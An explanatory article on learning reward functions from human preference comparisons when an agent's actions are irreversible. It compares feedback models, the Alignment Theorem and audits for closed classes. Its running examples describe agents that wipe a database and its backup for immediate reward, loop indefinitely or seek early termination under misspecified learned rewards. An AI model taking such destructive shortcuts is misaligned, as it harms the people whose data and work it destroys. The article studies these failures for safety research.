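# Learning from human preferences when an agent's actions cannot be undone

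## What preference learning is and what makes an action irreversible

Preference learning is a way of training an AI system on people's choices. A person looks at two examples of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A program uses many such choices to work out a numerical score that generally gives higher scores to the behaviour people picked, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour that scores well. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train the language models behind chatbots.

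A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and a designer ordinarily writes the rule that assigns them. This is easy for chess. *Reward Learning*, a lecture from a Stanford course (Van Roy, 2025), gives 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to all others. Nobody knows quite what rule to write for a household robot, and one that looks sensible may have loopholes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that left a game early because staying would have lost them points. Learning from people's comparisons of behaviours avoids some of these problems, since people can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither define nor demonstrate. Two research groups independently proposed this approach in 2011, according to the survey, and the name RLHF followed about ten years later.

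The rater, who may be a person or a model standing in for one, sees only a clip, which is a finite sequence of states and actions, and not what happens afterward. Often this matters little, because a robot that stumbles at the end of a clip gets up again. But if the last action permanently destroyed something, most of the harm comes after the clip ends.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states (the situations that can occur), a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. *Specification* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a queue at a service counter. The state is the number of people waiting, the actions are slow and fast service, and a new customer may arrive at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "serve fast when more than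 ten people are waiting".

A reward function assigns a number to each state and action. For the queue, it could be minus the number of people waiting. To compare policies, we have to combine rewards over many steps, usually by discounting. We multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1, and add up the results. Van Roy (2025), in *Objectives*, interprets γ as the probability that the agent survives after each step. The agent's expected total reward then equals the discounted sum, and its expected lifespan is 1/(1−γ) steps, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

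The value of a state is the reward expected from that state onwards. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert warns that the literature also uses "value" to mean moral principles, often without marking the difference. Expected reward is the meaning that matters for comparing clips.

### Fitting a reward function to choices

In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind showed that comparisons could train large neural networks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes side by side:

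1. The agent acted in its environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to raise the predicted reward.
2. A program cut pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and sent them to a rater.
3. A second network, the reward predictor, learned to match all the choices collected so far, and its updated predictions went back to the agent.

The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or say they could not compare them, in which case the pair was excluded from the data.

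To get from choices to rewards one needs a feedback model, a formula that links the rater's choice to the rewards the learner is trying to infer. Christiano and colleagues used the sum of the rewards inside the clip, its partial return. Write R(A) and R(B) for the partial returns of clips A and B. The probability that the rater prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

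This is the logistic, or Bradley-Terry, model, which dates from 1952; chess ratings work on a similar principle. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the two sums. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. The more reliably raters prefer A, the larger the difference the learner infers, so their consistency sets the unit of reward. The comparisons don't determine the zero point when clips are of equal length, because adding the same number to the reward of every step then changes no prediction.

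The learner searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Put as a quantity to minimise, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)} \Big[\mu(A)\ln \hat P(A \succ B) + \mu(B)\ln \hat P(B \succ A)\Big]$$

Here r̂ is the current estimate of the reward function, and P̂ is the probability it implies. The label μ assigns 1 to the chosen clip and 0 to the other, or one half to each for a tie. A pair adds about 0.02 to the loss if the estimate gave the chosen clip a probability of 98%, and about 4 if it gave that clip 2%.

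Christiano and colleagues made several practical changes. They assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is clearly better. They averaged several reward predictors and sent raters the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most, though this selection reduced performance on some tasks. With 700 human choices per task, their agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 choices per game, were more mixed. Van Roy still taught the same formula and loss in a December 2025 lecture.

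However, these experiments did not test permanent damage. In the Atari games, the team hid the end of each game from the agent but still reset the game, which restored whatever the agent had lost.

### The long run

Discounting is a poor fit for systems that run for a very long time, such as Van Roy's example of an internet switch that takes up to a hundred million actions a second. Any particular discount factor γ would be arbitrary, so theorists often use the average reward per step instead.

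Suppose a machine earns 10 for each step it works and nothing while it is broken. Each step, a working machine has a 10% chance of breaking down, and a broken one has a 40% chance of returning to service.

- **Stationary distribution:** shares of time in each state that stay the same from one step to the next. For the machine they are 80% working and 20% broken: in each step 8% of the total moves from working to broken (a tenth of 80%) and 8% moves back (two fifths of 20%).
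- **Long-run average reward:** reward per step over an unlimited future, which textbooks call the gain. For the machine it is 0.8 × 10 = 8.
- **Relative value:** the total extra reward to expect from starting in one state, measured against the long-run average. It is +4 for a working machine and −16 for a broken one, so a breakdown costs 20 in all, and after that its effect has faded.
- **Closed class:** a set of states that the process can never leave once inside, and within which it can get from any state to any other. Working and broken together form one. If repairs stop, the broken state becomes a closed class by itself, and the long-run average drops from 8 to 0.

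If a process has a single closed class, it has a single stationary distribution and its starting point makes no difference in the long run, but if it has several closed classes, the starting point matters. *Dynamics* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a three-state process in which states 2 and 3 are permanent, so if it starts in either one, it stays there. If it starts in state 1, it ends up in state 2 or state 3, with probability one half each.

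*Value Functions* (Van Roy, 2025) shows that when γ is close to 1, the discounted value of a state is approximately its long-run average reward divided by 1−γ, plus its relative value. At γ = 0.99, the working machine is worth about 800 + 4 and the broken one about 800 − 16. The breakdown changes the discounted value little because the long-run average reward is the same from both states.

### Irreversible actions

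An action is irreversible if it leaves the agent unable to return to some earlier state, whatever it does next. For example, deleting the only copy of a file is irreversible, but moving it to the recycle bin is not, because the agent can still restore it.

Whether an action is irreversible is separate from how much harm it causes. In one version of the queue, Van Roy allows room for twenty people. A customer who finds it full leaves, which carries a penalty of 500, compared with 30 for a step of fast service. That is a serious loss, but the queue drains and can still reach any length.

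Many irreversible actions are desirable. Another of Van Roy's examples is a vendor with a fixed stock of concert tickets. Each sale permanently reduces the stock, but the vendor wants to sell because unsold tickets are worthless once the concert begins. Spending a budget on its intended purpose is similar. Judging whether an irreversible action is bad requires knowing what the agent could have earned or done from the states it gave up.

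The definition also depends on what the state includes. When a person and a chatbot take turns writing a text, Van Roy takes the state to be everything written so far. No earlier state can ever return, so every sentence is irreversible, even a harmless one. Including the date and time in the state would also make every action irreversible. Anyone who audits a system for irreversible actions must therefore first decide which features of the world count. The definition also sets no limit on how long recovery can take. If the broken machine had a one in ten thousand chance of recovering at each step, the breakdown would count as reversible, even though recovery would take ten thousand steps on average.

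### The backup example

The smallest case that shows the difficulty has two states. An agent that maintains a database can take a careful step, which does a little work and leaves the data and their backup intact, or a shortcut, which finishes a large job at once by wiping both.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | careful step | 1 | Intact |
| Intact | shortcut | 5 | Ruined |
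| Ruined | any | 0 | Ruined |

An agent that always takes careful steps earns an average reward of 1 per step. One that takes the shortcut at any point has a long-run average of 0, despite the reward of 5 it collects. With discounting, the better choice depends on the discount factor γ. Taking careful steps forever is worth 1/(1−γ) and the shortcut is worth 5, so the two are equal at γ = 0.8, which corresponds to an expected lifespan of five steps. At γ = 0.99, careful steps are worth 100 and the shortcut is still worth 5.

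Relative value does not reflect this loss, although it did reflect the machine's breakdown. Under the careful policy, Intact earns exactly its average of 1 and Ruined exactly its average of 0. If each state is measured against its own average, both have a relative value of 0, and the loss shows up only in the difference between the averages.

A rater might compare two ten-step clips that both start in Intact. The careful clip has ten careful steps, for a total of 10, and ends in Intact. The shortcut clip has nine careful steps and then the shortcut, for a total of 9 + 5 = 14, and ends in Ruined. The first nine steps are identical and cancel out, leaving a difference of 5 against 1 in the last step. If the rater goes by the partial return, the logistic formula gives a 98% chance of choosing the shortcut clip, or 93% with the allowance for random answers. Neither clip includes the zeros that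 follow in Ruined. If both clips continued, with careful steps in one and zeros in the other, the totals would be equal after fourteen steps, and the careful clip would be ahead from the fifteenth.

A real rater might choose the shortcut clip because they count only what happened on the screen, or the careful clip because they think about the next day. The learner sees the choice but not the reason for it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the same ambiguity with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her AI assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and chose them for her health, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

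If raters consistently choose the careful clip, a learner using the formula of Christiano and colleagues must wrongly infer that a careful step has a higher reward than the shortcut. If they choose the shortcut clip, it correctly infers that the shortcut has the higher reward, but learns nothing about the reward of a step in Ruined. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a feedback model that also counts what the rater expects after the clip, but its theory assumes that the rater regards a clip's effects as temporary, and the step into Ruined is permanent. What does a learner infer from a rater's choice between these two clips, and when does that inference produce an agent that takes the shortcut?

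## What each feedback model assumes about the time after the clip

A learner's feedback model determines what it infers from a choice between the careful clip and the shortcut clip. The common models all use the logistic formula but differ in how they score each clip. An auditor can test what a model assumes about the future by comparing its scores for two clips that contain the same rewards but end in different states. If the scores are equal, the model treats all endings as equally good. If they differ, the auditor should find out whether the difference comes from the rater's forecast of the future or from one that the learner computes.

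### Three ways to score a clip

Take a clip of T steps, in which the agent takes action a_t in state s_t and finishes in state s_T. Its partial return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)$$

The formula does not include the final state s_T. Leaving it out requires a slightly weaker assumption than that nothing happens after the clip. Adding the same number to every clip's score changes no prediction, so the formula also fits raters who think carefully about the future but expect it to be equally good after every clip.

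Cumulative advantage needs two more quantities. V\*(s) is the reward to expect from state s onwards if the agent always acts as well as possible. Q\*(s,a) is the same, except that the agent takes action a first. The score is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[Q^*(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_t)\big]$$

Each term is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed the negative of this score, called regret, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. The score depends on the future at every step, because Q\* includes everything that follows an action.

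Marklund and Van Roy propose the bootstrapped return, which adds a forecast to the partial return:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

This V has no asterisk because it is whatever the rater expects to follow from the last state, and the rater may be wrong.

In the backup example with a discount factor of 0.99, Intact is worth 100 and Ruined is worth 0. A careful step has Q\* = 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so its advantage is 0. The shortcut has Q\* = 5, so its advantage is −95. If the rater's forecast is correct, the two clips score as follows:

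| Score | Careful clip | Shortcut clip | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 10 | 14 | Shortcut, 98% |
| Cumulative advantage | 0 | −95 | Careful, almost certain |
| Bootstrapped return | 10 + 100 = 110 | 14 + 0 = 14 | Careful, almost certain |

A gap of 95 gives the shortcut clip less than a 1 in 10^41 chance of being preferred, and no real rater is that consistent. These sums count rewards inside the clip in full. If we also discount from the clip's first step, both gaps are 87.

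The two scores agree because the values of the intermediate states cancel when actions have predictable results and there is no discounting. The cumulative advantage then becomes the partial return plus V\*(s_T) minus V\*(s_0). Both clips start in Intact, so V\*(s_0) also cancels when the clips are compared. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) discusses a closely related model, change in expected return, which assumes the best policy and a rater who knows how the environment works, whereas the bootstrapped return assumes neither.

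Knox and colleagues illustrate what partial return leaves out with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe and heads for the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The scrape reduces the second clip's reward, while the crash falls outside the first clip, so the first clip has the higher partial return. Cumulative advantage ranks the second clip higher, as does any sensible forecast of what follows. The shortcut clip is harder to defend against than the first car clip. It shows the destructive action, but partial return still rates it higher because the action earns reward immediately.

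### Luck and mistaken beliefs

Cumulative advantage measures the quality of decisions, so a bad gamble scores badly even when it turns out well. If the shortcut wipes the data only 10% of the time, it is still a mistake at a discount factor of 0.99, since Q\* = 5 + 0.99 × 0.9 × 100 = 94.1, against 100 for a careful step. Consider a clip in which the agent took the shortcut and the data survived. A rater who judges by bootstrapped return scores it 114, against 110 for the careful clip, and picks it 98% of the time. A rater who judges by cumulative advantage scores it −5.9, against 0, and picks the careful clip more than 99% of the time. The bootstrapped model does no harm here if the learner knows about the 10% risk from elsewhere, because the learner uses the choices to infer rewards and plans for itself, but this does not protect a learner that has seen only lucky clips.

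Cumulative advantage can lead a learner to the wrong reward when the rater has mistaken beliefs. Suppose a rater wrongly thinks that the system restores the data after every shortcut. The best policy would then be to take the shortcut at every step, which is worth 500, and each careful step would give up 4. The rater therefore picks the shortcut clip 98% of the time. A learner that uses cumulative advantage, and knows that the data are really gone, has to find a reward that fits these choices. If a careful step earns 1 and Ruined earns 0, the only reward for the shortcut that fits is 500, and an agent that maximises this reward wipes the data at the first opportunity.

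A learner that uses the bootstrapped return can attribute the same mistake to the rater's beliefs. It infers that the rater expects Ruined to be as good as Intact, and that the shortcut earns 5. Since it knows that the loss is permanent, it takes careful steps. Marklund and Van Roy make this point with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A rater who wrongly believes that the left edge leads round to the right prefers that the robot go left, and a learner using cumulative advantage concludes that there is a large reward on the left.

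The bootstrapped return therefore asks less of the rater, but it gives the learner an additional unknown number for every state.

### What unlimited data could reveal

Knox and colleagues consider raters who always follow the feedback model and compare every pair of clips of a given length over and over. They call the model identifiable if every reward function that best fits these comparisons has the same best policies as the true reward function. They prove that cumulative advantage is identifiable. Clips made up entirely of best actions score zero and all others score less, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are best in each state.

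They also prove that partial return can fail this test even when raters follow that model exactly. One such failure occurs when raters never make errors. For example, a safe action might earn 0, while a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. Error-free raters would rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss. They would give the same rankings if the win were 9, so the learner can't tell from the rankings whether the gamble is worth taking, as it is at 11 but not at 9. Occasional errors would help here because their frequency shows how much the returns of two clips differ.

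Tasks that can end early cause another failure, as the backup example shows. Suppose the designer treats Ruined as the end of the task, with zero reward from then on, and shows raters only clips of equal length that don't continue past that point. If we subtract 2 from each step's reward, a careful step earns −1 and the shortcut earns 3. Because the clips are equally long, the predictions about the raters don't change. But the agent now loses 1 for each step that the data survive, so its best policy is to destroy them immediately.

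When clips are a single step long, it is also impossible to infer the discount factor under partial return, because a clip contains no later rewards to discount. Careful steps beat the shortcut only when the discount factor is above 0.8, so we can't tell from these data whether it is high enough that the agent should keep the backup.

These proofs concern ideal raters, but in an experiment with 50 people, cumulative advantage did predict choices better than partial return. It is harder to compute, because each time the learner adjusts its estimate of the reward, the best policy may change, and every advantage with it. To avoid this problem, Knox and colleagues approximated the advantages from a set of policies prepared in advance.

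### The Alignment Theorem

Cumulative advantage depends on correct beliefs, so Marklund and Van Roy looked for conditions under which choices between short clips reveal what a person wants over an unlimited future, whatever that person believes. Their Alignment Theorem has four parts:

1. **Preferences over unlimited futures.** A person compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over endless sequences of states and actions. A reward function expresses these preferences if the person always prefers the lottery with the greater expected discounted reward as the discount factor approaches 1. In effect, the higher long-run average reward wins, and relative value breaks ties.
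2. **Axiom 1.** Some reward function expresses the person's preferences.
3. **Axiom 2.** The rater has in mind one policy and one set of transition probabilities for whatever follows a clip. They prefer clip A to clip B exactly when they would prefer the endless future that begins with A and continues in that way. This imagined process must have a unique stationary distribution.
4. **Conclusion.** There is a reward function r and a forecast V whose bootstrapped returns reproduce the rater's preferences between clips. In any such pair, r by itself expresses the person's preferences over unlimited futures.

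Requiring a unique stationary distribution is the wash-out assumption that nothing in a clip changes the long-run share of time spent in each state. Marklund and Van Roy interpret it as a belief that each clip "bears transient impact on the future state evolution". The assumption is easy to miss because it appears only in the definition of the set from which the imagined process must come, not in the formula for the bootstrapped return. An auditor therefore has to read the theorem's conditions as well as the score, and look for wording such as "does not depend on the initial state".

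The proof begins by subtracting the long-run average reward of the imagined future from every reward. Since this average is the same after every clip, subtracting it leaves the preferences unchanged. If the average depended on the clip's last state, the amount subtracted would vary and could change which future looks better.

The proof then sums the reward left after subtracting the average, over the whole future. This total is finite because expected reward converges to that average. It equals the sum over the clip plus the relative value of the clip's last state, and so is a bootstrapped return. If the average were higher after one clip than after another, the difference between their totals would grow without limit.

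Marklund and Van Roy show that any reward function that produces the same choices must equal the true one up to a positive scale factor and a constant. They do this by comparing clips that end in the same state, so that the forecasts cancel.

The backup example fails the condition if the rater expects careful steps after the clip, because the long-run average is then 1 from Intact and 0 from Ruined. But the condition applies to the future the rater imagines, which may differ from the real one. A rater who expects somebody to eventually restore the data satisfies it, even if nobody will. So does a rater who thinks the agent has a 10% chance of taking the shortcut at any step. This rater expects the data to be lost eventually, so the average is 0 from both states and Intact is worth only 14 more than Ruined. The careful clip then scores 24 and the shortcut clip 14. Of these raters, only the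 one who correctly sees that the loss is permanent and avoidable violates the condition.

Raters who ignore the future can also violate Axiom 2 as stated. To handle them, Marklund and Van Roy add a fictitious state with zero reward, which the agent enters after every clip and never leaves. This technical device also describes exactly what partial return assumes, which is that the same zero-reward future follows every clip.

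### When the learner assumes the wrong model

Nobody knows which score raters use in practice, so Marklund and Van Roy work out whether a learner with unlimited data would recover a reward function that matches the person's goals. For choices based on cumulative advantage, they assume the learner knows the true transition probabilities.

| Raters choose by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
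|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if raters' beliefs are correct | Only if raters' beliefs are correct | Only if raters' beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped return does at least as well as the others in every row. It can model raters who use partial return by setting every forecast to zero. But it cannot correct for the mistaken beliefs of raters who judge by cumulative advantage, because those beliefs are already part of each action's score and no forecast of the last state can separate them out.

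Even when the rater's beliefs are correct, advantages can replace rewards only in the environment the rater worked them out for. In the backup example, the advantages are 0 for a careful step and −95 for the shortcut. If an engineer later adds an automatic restore, the shortcut becomes the best action at every step under the true rewards, but an agent that still uses the old advantages will avoid it.

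Partial return fails on bootstrapped choices. Suppose one action earns 0 and leads to a state with a forecast of 1, while another earns 0.5 and leads to a state with a forecast of −1. Their scores are 1 and −0.5, so the rater picks the action with the lower reward 82% of the time. If this pair is common enough in the data, the learner wrongly assigns that action the higher reward. In their later paper, Marklund and colleagues consider data made up of comparisons between two transitions from the same state, with enough variety to link all the states. They prove that the learned reward then equals the rater's forecast plus a constant.

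Their example of the damage has three states: a common state that earns 0, a stepping stone that earns −1, and a goal that earns a large reward M. The agent must cross the stepping stone to reach the goal, and it returns from the goal to the common state. With M = 20 and a one in fifteen chance of leaving the common state at each step, the best policy averages about 1.1 per step. The learned reward makes the agent stay on the stepping stone forever and earn −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues point to similar behaviour in an earlier experiment on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent stopped at the top of a ladder that it should have used to reach a key. In the three-state example the agent can get from any state to any other, so assuming partial return can lead to very bad behaviour even when every effect fades.

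Marklund and Van Roy tested their own model on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated raters. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, and their shared reward function gave 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. One rater believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out the opposite side, and so put a high value on the other corners. The raters compared random clips of length three and chose by bootstrapped return with logistic noise. The learner recovered the reward function from either rater's choices. When the two clips in each pair ended in different states, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error in the rewards to 0.1.

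That is a lot of data for a problem with only 25 rewards and 25 forecasts to learn, even though the raters followed the learner's model exactly. Learning also became much slower when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied one rater's forecasts by 2, 4 and 8. This suggests that learning may also be slow when harm is lasting, because the forecasts then differ widely. Pairs of clips that end in the same state sped up learning, because their forecasts cancel. In the backup example, a rater could compare the shortcut with a step that starts in Ruined. Both end in Ruined, so the choice depends only on the rewards of 5 and 0.

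The goal in this experiment is permanent too, since both raters believed the robot would stay there once it arrived. This does not violate the wash-out assumption, because they expected the robot to reach the goal from every starting point. The assumption rules out imagined futures whose long-run outcome depends on the clip.

### Which agent the rater imagines

Any forecast depends on how the agent will act after the clip. Cumulative advantage assumes perfect behaviour, which can be dangerous if the agent performs worse. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but an imperfectly trained agent may go over the edge. They replace the best policy in the cumulative advantage with the policy the rater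 expects the agent to have.

They also prove that if the rater misjudges the value of one action in one state by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1−γ), which is 100δ at a discount factor of 0.99. The proof assumes one-step clips, raters who make no errors, and a policy that stores each state separately.

In a test with simulated raters, some agents on a 7-by-7 grid with cliffs acted at random part of the time. When an agent did so half the time, feedback from raters who knew this led to an average return of −7.36, against −8.45 from raters who assumed perfect control. When the agent had perfect control, the return fell from 7.92 to 3.47 if raters wrongly assumed that half its actions were random. At 10% randomness, however, raters who assumed perfect control did better than raters who knew the truth, by 3.11 to 1.47.

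Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, ask the rater to forecast only the agent on the screen. SP3O is a method that trains a policy directly on choices between clips, without fitting a reward function first. For a clip of L steps, numbered from 1, the score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L)$$

Here Q̂ is the rater's estimate of the reward from the last action onwards if the current policy continues, with an error of at most ν. Assmus and colleagues place this model between partial return and regret. It includes future reward, but the rater does not need to know the best policy.

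In the backup example, this means an accurate rater penalizes the shortcut least when the agent takes it most often and most needs the warning. If the current agent always takes careful steps, the careful clip leads by 87. If the agent nearly always takes the shortcut, the data will probably not survive the next step anyway, so the lead falls to about 0.9 and the rater picks the careful clip only about 70% of the time.

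SP3O does not need the wash-out assumption, because a discount factor below 1 keeps every forecast finite. However, discounting also gives little weight to harm in the distant future. Longer clips reduce the weight of the rater's forecasting error, which enters as γ^(L−1)ν, but fewer of them fit into the same viewing time. At γ = 0.99, even a 50-step clip leaves 61% of the error.

On three simulated robots, SP3O beat three other methods on the longest runs with at least one of the clip lengths tested. The simulated raters had an unusual advantage because their forecast was the reward the agent went on to collect in the recorded run. Assmus and colleagues also left out environments in which runs often end early, so the comparison shows little about permanent failure.

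### One response as a complete episode

With language models, raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt. The clip is then a single step, in which the state is the conversation so far and the action is the whole response. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes how the developers of systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 fitted partial return to these one-step clips, then trained the model to maximize the score of each response separately.

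Treating a language model's response as a complete episode sets the discount factor to zero, so whatever the user does next is ignored. This holds even though the model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because the user does not act between tokens and the score arrives only at the end. Knox and colleagues found no justification for a zero discount factor in conversations with several turns. The data cannot justify it either, because one-step clips fit every discount factor equally well.

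They propose interpreting the same procedure differently. If raters judge a response by where it is likely to lead, the learned score estimates the response's advantage. Choosing the response with the greatest advantage is correct for any discount factor, and the training code stays the same. But the agent now relies entirely on the rater to foresee the consequences. In the backup example, a rater who foresees the loss rates the shortcut 95 points below a careful step, and the agent avoids it. A rater who looks only at the immediate result rates the shortcut 4 points above the careful step, and the agent takes it.

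Developers can run into trouble when they use such a score as a reward and add it up over many steps. With exact advantages this is harmless, because the best action scores zero in every state and the agent can do no better than keep choosing it. But learned advantages contain errors that accumulate. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared agents that added up the learned advantages with agents that simply took the highest-scoring action at each step. The results differed in 75 runs, 73 of them in the predicted direction. An agent tended never to finish if it could repeat a loop with a positive total, and tended to look for a way to end the task if every loop had a negative total.

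Suppose the learned advantage of a careful step is −0.1 instead of 0, the shortcut that wipes the data scores −95, and the task ends when the data are gone. An agent that picks the highest score at each step still chooses the careful step. An agent that adds up scores without discounting prefers to wipe the data if the task would otherwise take more than 950 careful steps, since those would lose more than 95 in total. Knox and colleagues reduced this kind of error by including steps from after the end of the task in the clips, with zero reward. This moved the best score in each state closer to zero, but not all the way.

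## How to check whether effects fade in a given environment

The Alignment Theorem of Marklund and Van Roy covers only raters who imagine a future with a unique stationary distribution. Whether a real environment has one depends only on which states can follow which. An auditor who can list the states can check this without knowing any rewards. Environments with too many states to list need rougher methods, which can mistake reversible actions for irreversible ones or the reverse.

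### Counting closed classes

The check applies to one policy at a time. Finding out whether the theorem covers a group of raters requires the policy they expect the agent to follow. Predicting what will happen after release requires the trained policy.

1. List the states. Include everything that someone would have to rebuild after an accident, such as the backup, and leave out clocks and logs, which never return to an earlier value.
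2. For each state, note every state that can come next under the policy, however unlikely.
3. Group the states that can reach one another, directly or through other states. Graph theory calls such a group a strongly connected component, and standard software finds them quickly.
4. Pick out the groups with no transition to a state outside. These are the closed classes. The process eventually leaves every other group for good.
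5. Count the closed classes. The stationary distribution is unique only if there is just one.
6. If there are several, work out the long-run average reward of each and compare them.

Suppose an agent sets up and runs a database, and one time in five it forgets to switch on backups.

| State | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | Backed up 80%, Unprotected 20% |
| Backed up | 1 | Backed up 90%, Restoring 10% |
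| Restoring | 0 | Backed up 90%, Restoring 10% |
| Unprotected | 2 | Unprotected 90%, Patchy 10% |
| Patchy | 0.5 | Patchy 50%, Searching 50% |
| Searching | 0 | Patchy 50%, Searching 50% |

Unprotected earns more because the agent spends no time on backups. Eventually a disk fault destroys part of the data. From then on the agent alternates between answering from what is left and searching old emails for the rest.

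Backed up and Restoring can reach each other, and so can Patchy and Searching. New and Unprotected each form a separate group, but the process can leave both, so only the two pairs are closed classes. In the first pair, the process spends 90% of its time in Backed up and 10% in Restoring, so its average reward is 0.9. In the second, it divides its time equally between the two states and averages 0.25. A clip could make the first pair look worse, since five steps in Unprotected earn 10 and five in Backed up earn 5.

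The result depends on how finely the auditor divides the states. If we merge Backed up and Unprotected into one state called Live, then Live can lead to Patchy, and only one closed class remains. The unchanged environment now passes the check.

The last step requires knowing the rewards, which the learner is still trying to find. Two closed classes might have the same average reward per step, in which case ending up in one rather than the other makes no difference to the long-run average. Tsitsiklis (2007), in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, treats such equality as a numerical coincidence that nobody can confirm without solving both parts of the problem. It is safer to assume the averages differ until somebody has compared them.

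### What the textbook types permit

Textbooks classify decision processes by what happens under all their policies. A process is called irreducible under a given policy if all its states form a single closed class. The other terms describe the environment as a whole.

| Type | Definition | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Irreducible under every policy | No permanent change |
| Unichain | One closed class under every policy, perhaps with other states that the process leaves for good | Permanent loss of a state, but only if every policy loses it eventually |
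| Communicating | Some policy leads from any state to any other | Lasting harm only if the agent fails to repair it |
| Weakly communicating | A closed set of states that can all reach one another under some policy, perhaps with others that every policy leaves for good | Permanent loss of those other states |
| Multichain | Two or more closed classes under at least one policy | Different long-run results from different starting points |

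Every recurrent process is both unichain and communicating, and every unichain or communicating process is also weakly communicating. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) calls all other processes noncommunicating.

The backup example is noncommunicating, because nothing leads out of Ruined and an agent that takes only careful steps never leaves Intact. If an engineer adds a restore action, the damage can be repaired and the process becomes communicating. It is still multichain, because the damage does not wear off by itself. If an agent takes only careful steps in Intact and never uses the restore action in Ruined, both states are closed.

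*Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) makes a similar point by joining two unichain processes with one route in each direction. The agent can always cross between them, but the combined process is generally not unichain, because a policy may never use either route.

Papers use "multichain" in two ways. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) uses it only for processes that are not unichain, as in the table. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) uses it for the most general type, which includes all the others.

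Some of these properties are much easier to check than others. You can test whether a process is communicating by drawing the transitions for all actions in one diagram and checking whether every state can reach every other. Weak communication is also quick to check, and Tsitsiklis shows that it guarantees the same best achievable long-run average from every state. No single action can then lower that average.

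The unichain property is harder to check because it concerns every policy. With twenty states and three actions in each, there are about 3.5 billion policies that always take the same action in the same state. Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether any such policy has several closed classes is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But *Optimal Nudging* (2015) cites a proof by Feinberg and Yang that the check is fast if the process keeps returning to some particular state under every policy.

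### A single closed class that nobody can leave

Suppose each careful step in the backup example has a 0.001 chance of an accident that wipes both the data and the backup. Every policy then ends in Ruined, which is the only closed class. The process is therefore unichain, with a unique stationary distribution and a long-run average reward of 0 from both states, so it passes the check even though nobody can repair the damage.

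The data last 1,000 careful steps on average, so Intact is worth 1,000 more than Ruined. An agent that takes the shortcut on its first step gains 5 and gives up about 1,000. The Alignment Theorem handles this case correctly, since the bootstrapped return is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 for the careful clip and 14 for the shortcut clip. But an agent trained only to maximise its long-run average has no reason to prefer careful steps, because both policies average 0.

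The result of the check can also change abruptly. The example fails if the chance of an accident is exactly zero but passes if it is one in a billion. Discounted values change gradually instead. At a discount factor of 0.99, raising the chance of an accident from zero to 0.001 only reduces the value of Intact from 100 to 91.

An auditor should therefore report how long effects last as well as the number of closed classes. With careful steps, the data have a 90% chance of surviving 100 steps and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. If the agent will run for only 100 steps, removing the accident from the list of transitions and recounting gives two closed classes, which better describes the choice the agent faces. Even communicating processes can recover very slowly, so *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) measures their size by how long it takes to get from any state to any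 other.

### Ergodic states and ergodic rewards

Loosely, a process is ergodic if its long-run averages don't depend on where it started, which a single closed class guarantees. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition for states, requiring that every state be reachable from every other and that the process not be stuck in a fixed cycle. It defines rewards as ergodic if the average over many runs at any given step equals the average over one endless run.

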